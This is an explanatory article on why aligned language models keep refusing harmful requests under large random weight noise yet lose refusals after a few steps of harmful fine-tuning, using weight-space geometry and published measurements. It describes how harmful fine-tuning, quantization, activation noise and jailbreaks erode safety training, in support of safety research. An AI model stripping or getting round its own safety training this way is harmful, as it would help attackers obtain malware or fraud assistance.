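# Why random weight changes leave an aligned language model safe and harmful fine-tuning does not

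## Weight space, safety training and the puzzle

A large language model predicts text using a very long list of numbers called weights, which developers set by training. Late in training, they teach the model, among other things, to refuse requests for help with harmful tasks such as malware and fraud. The result is called an aligned model. Researchers have found that such a model still refuses harmful requests after they add a good deal of random noise to every weight at once. But when they briefly train it on a handful of examples in which the assistant complies with such requests, most of the refusals disappear, even though the weights have hardly changed. The difference is largely due to geometry, and explaining it requires a few definitions.

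### A model as a single point

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B has 7.61 billion weights, according to its model card, 6.53 billion of them outside the embedding tables that turn pieces of text into numbers. We can write a model's weights in a fixed order as a list, θ = (θ₁, …, θ_d), where d is the number of weights. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, these d numbers fix a point in a d-dimensional space, called weight space. Every possible setting of the weights is a point in this space, though the vast majority would produce only gibberish. A checkpoint is one saved setting of the weights. We write θ₀ for the aligned checkpoint, the model as its developers released it after safety training.

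A change to the weights is then an arrow, Δθ, from one point to another. Its norm is its straight-line length, which Pythagoras' theorem gives in any number of dimensions:

‖Δθ‖ = √(Δθ₁² + Δθ₂² + … + Δθ_d²)

Because the sum runs over billions of terms, a tiny change to every weight can add up to a long arrow. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each weight produces an arrow of length close to σ√d, which is about 251 for σ = 0.003 and 7 billion weights. A unit vector u, an arrow of length 1 pointing the same way, describes the direction separately from the length. Two changes of equal length can have entirely different effects on a model if their directions differ.

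Training moves the point. It starts from a loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the text in the training examples. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), lists for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. One training step moves the weights a short way against the gradient:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here η, the learning rate, controls how long the step is. Common optimisers such as AdamW also rescale the gradient separately for each weight, which changes the step's direction somewhat. Fine-tuning runs more of these steps from an existing checkpoint, on a new and usually much smaller set of examples. The steps add up to one arrow from the first checkpoint to the last. Because the path can change direction, that arrow may be much shorter than the combined length of the steps.

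Safety training is itself a kind of fine-tuning. A model fresh from pretraining has learned to continue text from the web but has not been specifically trained to refuse anything. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, list the usual methods of safety training. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on example answers to instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. In direct preference optimisation, they train on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. All three methods change the same weights that hold the model's grammar and arithmetic. There need be no separate refusal module for an attacker to switch off, because whether the model refuses depends on its position in weight space.

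Harmful fine-tuning runs the same training loop on examples in which the assistant complies with harmful requests. Benign fine-tuning uses data with no harmful content, such as maths problems.

### The safe region

To talk about where in weight space a model is safe, one needs a number for safety. The standard one is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. *ACTR* (2026), a paper on the safety of multilingual models, gives the formula:

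ASR = (1/|D|) Σ I(Qᵢ)

D is the set of test requests, and I(Qᵢ) is 1 if the response to request Qᵢ fulfils its malicious intent and 0 if the model refuses. A common test set is AdvBench, whose main list has 520 harmful instructions. Peng and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0.19% on that list, or one instruction, for Llama-2-7B-chat, an aligned model from Meta.

Safety results depend on how a study decides what counts as an answer. Peng and colleagues searched the output for stock refusal phrases, whereas *ACTR* uses another language model as judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) collects cases in which the choice of judge reversed a ranking. In one, a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%. Gibberish contains no refusal phrase, so a keyword search counts it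 as a successful attack, but a judge that assesses whether the response would help an attacker should not. Peng and colleagues repeated their random-noise measurements with a second judge, a classifier called LLaMAGuard 2, and found a similar shape. The broad contrast therefore does not seem to depend on keyword matching, though the exact boundaries may well depend on it.

With a judge and a test set fixed, every point θ has an attack success rate S(θ). Choose a threshold τ, say 10%, and the safe region is the set

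{θ : S(θ) ≤ τ}

which contains θ₀ if safety training has worked. Nothing in the definition says that the region is round, or convex, or even in one piece.

### How far to the edge

Now stand at θ₀, pick a direction u and walk in a straight line until the attack success rate first climbs past the threshold. The length of the walk is the exit distance:

r(u) = the largest t such that θ₀ + su stays in the safe region for every s between 0 and t

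In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) use the same function to estimate the volume of the region in which a network's behaviour stays close to the original. They find the region's radius along each random direction by binary search. If behaviour is measured by attack success rate, this radius is the exit distance. If a fine-tuned checkpoint at distance ‖Δθ‖ from θ₀ is unsafe, the exit distance in that direction is therefore at most ‖Δθ‖, whatever path the training took.

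How safe θ₀ is depends on the direction of the weight change, because r(u) can vary widely. *Through the River* (2025) describes the loss of a network in training as a winding ravine with steep walls and a nearly flat floor. If we straighten the ravine and draw it as an ellipse centred on θ₀, reaching 1,000 units from the centre lengthwise and 1 unit crosswise, then a change along the floor stays inside the ellipse for 1,000 units, while a change straight towards a wall leaves it after 1.

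The drawing misleads in one important way, though. On paper, a walker who picks a direction at random nearly always hits a wall soon: about 94% of directions lead out within 10 units. For most exits to be far away, the long axes have to outnumber the thin ones enormously, and this is where the dimensions come in. For an ellipse with any number of axes, of half-lengths R₁, R₂ and so on, the exit distance obeys

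1/r(u)² = u₁²/R₁² + u₂²/R₂² + … + u_d²/R_d²

For a random unit vector u in d dimensions, each uᵢ² averages only 1/d. Suppose the valley has 7 billion axes, one with half-length 1 and the rest with half-length 1,000. The thin axis then adds almost nothing to the sum, and the distance to the valley's edge is very nearly 1,000 units in almost every direction. Even a thousand thin axes would reduce the typical distance only to about 935 units. But someone who knows where a thin axis lies can move along it and leave the valley after 1 unit.

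Scherlis and Belrose derive the general version, in which r(u)² for a random direction is close to the harmonic mean of the squared half-lengths, but they warn that outlying axes in real networks upset the approximation. The example's lopsided mix of axes resembles what has been measured for training losses. *AMUSE* (2026) summarises measurements in which the loss curves sharply in a few directions and much less in most others. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) similarly model safety as sensitive to a small set of directions and barely affected by the others. A loss is not an attack success rate, so whether the safe region has the same shape needs to be measured.

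### Two meanings of "basin"

Much of the literature calls the area around a good checkpoint a basin. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, complained that researchers often use the word loosely for any area of low loss, and proposed a strict definition based on convex sets. Usage still varies. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) calls a basin wide if the loss rises slowly "in most directions", so a wide basin can still have directions in which the loss rises steeply.

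Applied to safety, the word can mean either the whole safe region around θ₀, including any thin parts, or a ball around θ₀ whose radius was measured along random directions. The two are the same if the region is round, but they differ greatly in the valley with 7 billion axes. Measurements along random directions there suggest a ball of radius 1,000, which extends 999 units beyond the thin walls on each side.

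Peng and colleagues, who coined the term "safety basin" in 2024, use it in both senses. They define it as a neighbourhood of the aligned model within which random perturbations leave safety intact and outside which safety drops sharply. Later they write that harmful fine-tuning moves the model out of the basin, and that a model stays safe as long as fine-tuning keeps it inside. If the basin is the whole safe region, this last claim is true by definition and explains nothing, whereas it is a prediction that could prove false if the basin is the neighbourhood measured with random perturbations.

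*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on safer fine-tuning, presents the two pictures side by side. It formally defines a "safety basin" as a patch where S stays below a threshold, on a plane through weight space spanned by two random directions. Its "narrow safety basin" is the same kind of patch on a different plane, which runs through θ₀ along the direction of safety training and the direction of harmful fine-tuning. This second patch is long one way and short the other. The wide and narrow basins are two cuts through a single region, so they are compatible descriptions of the landscape.

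They also argue that moving at right angles to the direction of safety training is what quickly destroys safety. But they found that random directions, which leave safety intact, are also almost at right angles to it, with a cosine similarity of about 0.008 (0 would be an exact right angle), so the angle cannot be the full explanation.

### 251 against 0.07

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) give figures for both random weight changes and harmful fine-tuning on one model, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. For the random changes, they added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.003 to the weights. They report a noise norm of 250.99, which matches σ√d for 7 billion weights. The model's expected safety score on AdvBench stayed at 0.9 or better, so "harmless" here means an average attack success rate of at most about 10%.

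For comparison, they fine-tuned the model on AdvBench data for ten steps. It quickly learned to open its replies with an agreeable phrase, and its refusals collapsed, while its scores in maths, coding and general knowledge held up. They report that fine-tuning on AdvBench moved the weights a distance of 0.071.

The random noise moved the model about 3,500 times as far through weight space as the harmful fine-tuning run did. If each change were spread evenly over the weights, the fine-tuning would change each weight by less than 0.000001 and the noise would change each by 0.003.

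The same benchmark supplied both the training data and the safety test, which could exaggerate the attack's success, but other experiments avoid this problem. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on ten harmful examples from a separate collection, and the attack success rate on the 520 AdvBench instructions rose from 0.19% to 85.2%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ten synthetic harmful examples were enough to degrade refusal in the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

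Chen and colleagues classify the AdvBench run as inside the basin because 0.071 is less than 251. That is correct if "basin" means a ball measured along random directions, but not if it means a safe region, because the model had lost its refusals by the end of the run. They also list a far smaller radius, 0.01, within which they can prove a guarantee, and the run falls outside it.

The exit distance from this checkpoint is roughly 251 or more along a typical random direction, but apparently no more than 0.07 along at least one direction. It is not so strange that the many-dimensional valley has such a direction, but ten steps of ordinary training were enough to find it in a space of 7 billion dimensions. Why do random directions miss it so reliably, and what information does a gradient computed from a few harmful examples contain that a random draw lacks?

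## What happens when the weights are perturbed at random

Both questions rest on the assumption that random directions miss the harmful ones. Researchers have tested this in a few experiments by adding noise to an aligned model's weights and counting how many harmful requests it then answers. The experiments differ in how the noise is scaled, which requests are used and how the answers are judged. Two groups found that refusals survive a lot of noise, while a third concluded that safety training is fragile even against simple disturbances.

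### Noise in proportion to each layer

Peng and colleagues first draw a random number from a Gaussian distribution for every weight. Together these numbers form a random direction d. Before adding it to the model, they adjust its size separately in each layer, because the size of a weight can be somewhat arbitrary. In many networks, you could multiply one layer's weights by ten, divide the next layer's by ten and get the same outputs. Noise of a fixed size would then matter ten times less in the first layer and ten times more in the second, so the model would seem more or less robust even though it behaves identically.

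To avoid this, they make the noise in each layer as long as that layer's own list of weights:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖

Here dᵢ is the part of the random direction in layer i, and θᵢ is that layer's weights. They then test models at θ₀ + αd̂, with α from −0.5 to 0.5. At α = 0.1, the noise in each layer is 10% as long as that layer's weights, so the whole change is 10% as long as θ₀. At α = ±0.5, the change is half as long as θ₀.

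They divide the line into 20 steps. At each step, the perturbed model answers the first 80 requests in AdvBench, always choosing the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). The keyword search then scores the replies, so each request counts for 1.25 percentage points.

Peng and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a chat model built on Llama 2. Without noise, all four refuse nearly every request on the full list, with attack success rates between 0.19% and 2.5%. The rate hardly changes within a region around each model's original weights, then rises abruptly outside it, a pattern they compare to a step function. The width of this region and the attack success rate within it vary from model to model. The same pattern appears on planes spanned by two random directions, and on a second set of requests covering 11 kinds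 of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit.

The floor also depends on the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. Each model had one. Llama-3 had no default, so Peng and colleagues gave it Llama-2's, which includes an instruction not to produce harmful content. The VISAGE score is the average safety margin over the points sampled along random directions. When they removed the system prompt from an older Mistral model, its score fell from 74 to 21 out of 100.

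Peng and colleagues sampled eight random directions for Llama-2-7B-chat, found that three gave nearly the same average as all eight, and used three from then on. Three directions are enough for a stable average, but even eight are too few to reliably find rare bad directions. If all eight had been safe out to some distance, we could say with 99% confidence only that at least 56% of all directions are safe that far out. With three directions, the figure is 22%.

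The steps along each line are also large. If a typical weight has a size of 0.02, a model with 7 billion weights has a norm of about 1,700, and neighbouring test points are about 84 units apart. The test could miss an unsafe stretch narrower than that.

### What the model does at the wall

A keyword search also counts gibberish as a success, so the wall could mark where the model starts to help willingly or where it breaks. Peng and colleagues print samples from five points along one random line through the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat, and the samples show both. At each point, they give the model an easy arithmetic problem about a startup's spending and a request for a tutorial on computer viruses.

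At α = 0.25, the model still refuses the virus request, though in different words from the original, but it fails the sum, answering that the question leaves out information. At α = −0.25, it gets the sum right and starts to comply with the virus request in fluent English. The tutorial may not have been much use to an attacker, since its first piece of advice is to identify the needs of the person you are trying to help. At both ends of the line, the model produces incoherent text. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stays low until α passes about 0.4 in either direction.

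Random noise can remove refusals from a model that still produces fluent text, but it takes a lot of noise. If the weights have a typical size of 0.02, the compliant model at α = −0.25 would be more than 400 units from the aligned checkpoint.

The change in wording at α = 0.25 also suggests why the floor looks so flat. Because the model always chooses the most likely token, noise has no visible effect until it makes a different token the most likely. A model would refuse every time whether it gave a refusal a probability of 99% or 60%. The noise may therefore weaken the tendency to refuse well before the attack success rate changes.

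In the earlier study, scores for maths, history and policy questions changed gradually under noise instead of staying flat and then collapsing. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, attribute this difference to scoring by the probabilities a model assigns to answers, which shift smoothly, whereas their own tests score the text it generates.

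Noise can also make a model safer. Without its system prompt, Vicuna was at a local peak of attack success, so slightly perturbed copies refused more often than the original. Peng and colleagues also tested six jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, from an existing collection. All six had previously worked on Llama-2-7B-chat. Four worked on their unperturbed copy, and some of the perturbed copies were much more resistant. Six prompts is a very small sample, but the result makes sense because the prompts were tuned to one particular model, and changing its weights can make them less effective.

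### The same noise on every weight

The figures of 251 and 0.071 come from a paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. The paper by Chen and colleagues is its first version, under a different title. Their random probe is simpler than the layer-by-layer one. They draw a Gaussian direction δ and test the model at θ₀ + αδ without rescaling, so α is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight.

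The two α scales are easy to confuse. In a layer whose weights have a typical size of 0.02, noise of 0.003 per weight corresponds to α = 0.15 on the layer-wise scale. Where the weights are smaller, the same noise is a larger proportional change. The total length of the noise, 251, is almost constant across random draws, with a standard deviation of about 0.002.

Chen and colleagues tested chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B on four benchmarks: MMLU for general language ability, GSM8K for maths, HumanEval for coding and AdvBench for safety. On each benchmark, performance stays nearly the same up to some noise level and then collapses. They report that different random directions give nearly identical curves.

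For Llama and Qwen, the flat area for safety is as wide as the one for general language ability, so noise strong enough to stop these models refusing is roughly strong enough to stop them working altogether. For Mistral, the safety area is significantly smaller, so at some noise levels the model can still hold a conversation but no longer refuses reliably.

Chen and colleagues rescale each benchmark so that the plotted values run from 0 to 1, so these curves show the shape of the change but not its size. A rise in attack success from 5% to 50% could look the same as a rise from 0% to 100%, and a value of zero means only that the model is doing as well as it does anywhere on the plot. For an absolute level, readers have to go back to the average safety score of 0.9 for Qwen2.5-7B.

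Larger models tolerate more noise. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, the smallest has a small flat area. Measured by the change to each weight, the largest model's flat area is nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. The largest model also has over four times as many weights as the 7-billion model, which roughly doubles the total distance again, so it can move about four times as far through weight space before it collapses. Peng and colleagues also found a wider safety basin in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama-2-chat than in the 7-billion one.

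Chen and colleagues report in the ICLR version that, inside the flat area, noise changes the wording of replies but refusals remain refusals, as in the Llama-2 sample. Models in the safe region therefore make similar decisions, though their text can vary a good deal.

### How many directions are safe

A few similar curves do not tell us how common unsafe directions are. To estimate that, Chen and colleagues use a standard statistical tool called the Clopper-Pearson bound. Suppose you draw n random perturbations and k of them turn out safe. The true share of safe directions, p, is unknown, but if it were very low then k safe draws would be an unlikely fluke. For 99% confidence, the lower bound is the value of p at which k or more safe draws would occur only 1% of the time:

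Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.01, summing from i = k to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of n. From 100,000 samples, they conclude with 99% confidence that over 90% of directions are safe.

If every draw is safe, the formula reduces to pⁿ = 0.01. This gives the 56% mentioned earlier for eight draws and 99.995% for 100,000, so a bound of 90% is modest for that many draws. The 90% bound would still hold if about 9,800 of the 100,000 draws had been unsafe, though it may just be a round threshold.

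The test leaves open whether the other 10% of directions are unsafe. A bigger sample could shrink that share but never remove it. Even if all 100,000 of 100,000 draws were safe, one direction in about 22,000 could still be unsafe. The test applies to someone who picks a direction at random, not to an attacker who can calculate an unsafe one.

In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues apply the same bound, again at 99% confidence, to the average safety score across noisy copies of a model. The 0.9 for Qwen2.5-7B is this kind of average, so it doesn't mean that 90% of directions are safe. Every noisy copy could answer 10% of harmful requests, or nine copies in ten could refuse them all while the tenth answers them all. With an average of 0.9, though, at most one copy in five could answer half the requests or more.

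It is also hard to tell how much noise the claim about directions refers to, because the ICLR version gives three different scales:

- 0.003 goes with the average safety score of 0.9 and the noise norm of 251.
- 0.01 goes with the claim that over 90% of directions are safe, although the appendix describes that test only up to 0.003.
- 0.03 appears in the same appendix, where it contradicts the main text.

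The smallest figure, 0.003, is the most believable, and it is safest to read the claim about directions as applying to noise of that size until the discrepancy is resolved. In the first version, the plot for Qwen2.5-7B ends at 0.01 on either side and already includes the collapse, so it would be strange if 90% of directions were safe at that level. Noise of 0.03 would have a norm of about 2,510, which is larger than the distance of 1,821 between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Chen and colleagues treat those two as separately pretrained models.

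A second discrepancy matters more for the comparison with harmful fine-tuning. The first version lists a fine-tuning run on AdvBench at a distance of 26.91, and the later version lists 0.071, though these may be different runs. The larger figure is plausible for ten steps with AdamW, which typically changes each weight by an amount close to the learning rate. If each of 7 billion weights moves by 0.00003 in the same direction at all ten steps, the total distance is about 25. If 26.91 is right, the noise moved the model about 9 times as far as the harmful fine-tuning did, instead of 3,500 times.

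### Evidence that noise does weaken refusals

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reach a much less reassuring conclusion in *Aligned but Fragile*. They perturbed Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct in three ways. The first was adding Gaussian noise to all the weights. The second was adding Gaussian noise to the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text, scaled to how much they normally vary. The third was 4-bit quantization, which saves memory by rounding numbers to a small set of values that can each be stored in 4 bits.

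They took their harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark (about 300, judging by the reported rates) and scored the replies with HarmBench's own classifier, with the safety model Llama Guard 3, and by checking whether each reply began with a refusal. The last three columns give the attack success rate under each method.

| Model and disturbance | Perplexity | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Refusal phrases |
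|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, undisturbed | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1 | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Strongest activation noise | 22.3 | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2-7B, undisturbed | 7.6 | 29.7% | 30.7% | 33.3% |
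| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 22.1 | 24.9% | 39.0% | 39.9% |
| 4-bit weights | 8.0 | 27.7% | 28.3% | 33.3% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 3,232 | 0.0% | 72.3% | 100.0% |

The last row shows most clearly why the metrics need caution. With both weights and activations at 4 bits, Qwen2-7B has a perplexity of over 3,000, so it can barely produce language. The search for refusal phrases counts every reply as a successful attack, the HarmBench classifier counts none, and Llama Guard 3 flags 72%. The Llama Guard result also complicates the random-noise experiments, in which Peng and colleagues used an earlier version as a second judge. If that version also tends to flag gibberish, its agreement with the keyword search is weak evidence that replies in the outer parts of the wall are genuine compliance.

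The weight-noise result also depends partly on the metric. With σ = 2, attack success on Llama-3-8B rises by 15 points according to refusal phrases and 14 according to Llama Guard 3, but only 6 according to the HarmBench classifier. On Qwen2-7B, it falls by nearly 5 points according to the HarmBench classifier but rises according to the other two measures. With 300 requests, changes of 4 to 6 points are not much larger than chance could produce. But the larger rises are harder to attribute to chance, and on Llama-3-8B all three measures rise at every level of weight noise in the table.

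Liu and colleagues do not give a unit for σ, the amount of noise. Thousandths would make sense. σ cannot be the standard deviation itself, because noise of size 1 would be far larger than ordinary weights and would break the model. If the unit is thousandths, σ = 2 means noise of 0.002 per weight and a total length of about 180, somewhat less than the 251 that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated.

But the same noise may damage some models more than others. Chen and colleagues plot Llama-3.1-8B only out to 0.004, compared with 0.01 for Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that Llama breaks at a lower noise level. Liu and colleagues find that σ = 2 more than doubles Llama-3-8B's perplexity, so the model is probably close to the edge of its flat area. At σ = 1, which damages its language less, attack success rises by only about 3 to 4 points.

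The two studies also use different requests, which may matter as much as the noise. Llama-3-8B answered 0.38% of AdvBench requests in the earlier study, with a protective system prompt, but here it answers around 10% of HarmBench requests without added noise. With a threshold of 10%, it would start outside the safe region by two of the three measures. HarmBench probably contains more requests that the model only just refuses, and a small disturbance could make it answer them.

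After Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B another 100 steps of ordinary safety training, noise with σ = 2 raised the attack success rate by 5 to 7 points, compared with 6 to 15 before the extra training. This fits the explanation that a model that refuses more firmly can tolerate more noise before it complies with harmful requests.

The effect of noise also depends on whether it is added to activations or weights. The strongest activation noise and the strongest weight noise in the table damage Llama-3-8B's perplexity about equally, yet Llama Guard 3 flags 63% of replies under activation noise and 22% under weight noise. The HarmBench classifier also detects more harm under activation noise, although the gap is smaller. Liu and colleagues cite earlier evidence of the same weakness from *Noise injection systemically degrades large language model safety guardrails* (Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz,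 2025), which studies activation noise.

These results are consistent with a wide safe region in weight space. Perturbing the weights changes the model once, and the changed model then handles every request. Activation noise leaves the weights unchanged and disturbs the computation itself, so a model could be robust to one but not the other, in which case it would not be robust to noise in general.

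Quantization is harder to classify because its rounding errors are neither random Gaussian noise nor aimed at refusals. Each weight's error depends on its own value and on the allowed values nearby. On Llama-3-8B, 4-bit weights raise attack success by about 10 points on every measure while barely affecting perplexity. This is worse for safety than weight noise with σ = 1, even though the noise does more damage to the model's language. On Qwen2-7B, the same quantization leaves attack success unchanged or slightly lower. So a change that nobody designed to be harmful can sometimes move the weights in a more sensitive direction than Gaussian noise does.

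Of the three disturbances, only weight noise changes the weights in random directions. Its worst result on Llama-3-8B is an attack success rate of 28%, up from 13%, with perplexity more than doubled. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on ten harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 85%. The models and requests differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but random noise has not produced a rate close to 85% in a model that still works well.

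## Why a random direction almost never points toward harm

Qwen2.5-7B's refusals survived random weight noise with a length of 251. That noise was spread over 7 billion perpendicular directions, so only a very small, easily calculated amount lay along any one of them. It is not clear whether this is enough to explain why the refusals survived.

### The angle between two directions

Let v be a unit vector in a fixed direction in weight space, such as the direction in which harmful fine-tuning moves the model, and let u be a unit vector drawn at random. Their overlap, u·v, is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point opposite ways and 0 if they are at right angles.

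A random direction u is equally likely to point any way, so we can rotate the axes until v lies along the first one. The overlap between u and v is then u's first coordinate. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The overlap therefore has a typical size of 1/√d. Springer and colleagues prove the same fact in matrix form, E[uuᵀ] = I/d, where I is the identity matrix.

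On a flat map, the typical overlap is 0.71. In 100 dimensions it is 0.1, and in 7 billion it is 0.000012, which puts the two directions within about a thousandth of a degree of a right angle. Larger overlaps are extremely rare:

P(|u·v| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/2)

For d = 7 billion, the chance of an overlap of even 0.001 is less than one in 10¹⁵¹⁹.

Yang and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.008 between random directions and the direction of safety training, which is hundreds of times larger than expected for two unrelated directions in the full weight space. A cosine of that size is typical in about 16,000 dimensions, so perhaps they compared small blocks of weights.

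Chen and colleagues argue that random noise has little effect because the directions that would lower a model's loss are so sparse that a Gaussian vector is very likely to be nearly orthogonal to them. But a tiny overlap can still matter if the vector is long enough. With a typical overlap of 0.000012, a vector of length 251 moves the weights 251 × 0.000012, or about 0.003, along v.

That is exactly the σ of the noise, because Gaussian noise looks the same however we turn the axes. Its movement along any chosen direction has standard deviation σ, whether the model has a thousand weights or 7 billion. Extra dimensions add movement in other directions, which makes the total longer, but they don't weaken the noise along v. So comparing the noise's total length, 251, with 0.071, the distance Chen and colleagues list for ten steps of harmful fine-tuning, makes the model look more robust than it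 is. If the fine-tuning moved the weights along v, the fairer comparison is 0.003 with 0.071.

### Blind noise and directed steps

To turn distances into effects, take some smooth measure of behaviour, B, such as the log-probability that the model complies with a particular request. (Attack success rate itself won't do, because it changes in jumps.) For small changes,

B(θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ B(θ₀) + g·Δθ

where g is the gradient of B. A step of length r straight along the gradient changes B by r‖g‖. Noise with scale σ changes it by about σ‖g‖, up or down, although the noise has length σ√d. For the same effect, then, blind noise has to be √d times as long as a directed step. With 7 billion weights, that is about 84,000 times.

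The √d ratio comes from research on image classifiers. Carefully chosen changes that were too small to see could make a classifier mislabel an image, yet the same classifier would tolerate much stronger random noise. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) worked out how the sizes of these two kinds of change are related in *Robustness of classifiers*.

In the simplest case, the boundary between two labels for an image is a flat plane. If the image lies a distance r* from the plane, the shortest way across is along the unit vector v perpendicular to it. Moving one unit in a random direction u changes the distance to the plane by only |u·v|, which is typically about 1/√d for an image made of d numbers. Reaching the plane along u therefore takes a step of length r*/|u·v|, or about √d r*. A colour image 224 pixels square consists of about 150,000 numbers, so random noise typically has to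 be nearly 400 times as large as the smallest label-changing step before it changes the label.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who can search for the worst change, but only within a random subspace of m dimensions. This attacker needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one that works in the full d-dimensional space. With a random 1% of the dimensions, the change needs to be only about ten times as long. An attacker can therefore do without most of the dimensions if the search within the rest is informed.

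They prove a similar result for curved boundaries that are flat enough, measuring flatness by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary. This requirement becomes much stricter in high dimensions, because a random direction takes so long to reach the boundary that even a slight bend can shift the crossing point a long way. They report that the estimates were very accurate for several image networks.

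For a model with 7 billion weights and a shortest exit of 0.071, their theorem guarantees the √d ratio only if the boundary's radius of curvature is at least 2.5 billion units. We can't assume that the boundary of the safe region is that flat. The theorem doesn't rule out that the ratio also holds for more curved boundaries.

Published figures suggest that either the shortest exit is only about 0.005 units long, rather than 0.071, or the ratio fails because curvature ends the basin well before the slope would. If the boundary were flat and 0.071 units away, a random change would typically cross it at a length of about 5,900. But Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B's coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.45 at σ = 0.005, a length of about 420, and to zero at σ = 0.006, a length of about 500. Its refusals fail at about the same noise level as its general language ability, so the model breaks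 at perhaps a tenth of the predicted distance.

A different kind of experiment shows how much random weight change a model can tolerate. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve small Sudoku puzzles without calculating gradients. At each step, they made 30 noisy copies of the model (σ = 0.001) and scored them. They then moved the model's weights by a weighted average of the 30 noise vectors, with positive coefficients for copies that scored above average and negative coefficients for those below.

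Each noise vector has a part along the gradient of the score and a perpendicular remainder. Averaging over the copies preserves the part along the gradient and shrinks the remainder, but only by a factor of √30. The model still moves an estimated 15,000 or so units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the direction of improvement.

With their settings, each update has a length of about 7.6, of which at most 0.0005 on average lies along the gradient. The rest adds up like a random walk, so after 500 updates the model should be about 170 units from its starting point. Its expected movement along the gradients totals at most 0.25. These totals are calculated from the published settings, but Dailey and colleagues cite measurements of drift that match the random-walk formula to within a few percent. The model still got better at Sudoku. Although the task was a puzzle rather than refusal,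 the proportions resemble those of the safety comparison, in that a change hundreds of units long can matter less than a directed change of a fraction of a unit.

### Average and largest curvature

The gradient describes only the slope at the starting point. If a model is at an optimum for some behaviour, the slope is zero and any damage comes from curvature.

Springer and colleagues begin from this assumption. They measure safety by the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal safe responses, and assume that the aligned model already matches the ideal exactly. For small changes, the loss of safety is then

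damage ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

The Fisher information matrix, F, measures how sharply the model's probabilities respond to changes in its weights. It has d perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, each with a curvature, called an eigenvalue. We number the eigenvalues from the largest, λ₁, down. If aᵢ is the distance moved along eigenvector i, the damage is half the sum of λᵢaᵢ².

A random change of length r has an average aᵢ² of r²/d in every direction. It therefore samples all the curvatures equally, whereas the worst change puts its whole length into the sharpest direction:

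average damage = r² Tr(F) / 2d

worst damage = r² λ₁ / 2

The trace, Tr(F), is the sum of all the eigenvalues, so Tr(F)/d is the average curvature. The formula for the average is the first part of Theorem 4.1 in Springer and colleagues' paper.

Suppose that 1,000 directions have a curvature of 1 and all the others have none. The average curvature is then 1,000 divided by 7 billion, so the worst change does 7 million times as much damage as a random change of the same length. Damage grows with the square of the distance, so a random change would have to be about 2,600 times as long to do as much damage. If only one direction were curved, that factor would again be √d, or about 84,000. If all directions were equally curved, random and worst-case changes of the same length would be equally harmful.

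The second part of the theorem is about how reliable the average is. The share of a random direction's squared length that falls in a fixed k-dimensional subspace is close to k/d, and the chance of a large relative deviation shrinks exponentially as k grows. Springer and colleagues use this to bound the damage by roughly (k/d)r²λ₁ when the k sharpest directions contain nearly all the curvature. They drop the term for curvature outside those k directions as negligible, but with 7 billion directions, many tiny curvatures could add up to more than a few large ones.

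The paper presents the theorem as a baseline that real fine-tuning departs from, partly because training can drift into sensitive directions. But the baseline should apply to random noise as long as the quadratic approximation holds.

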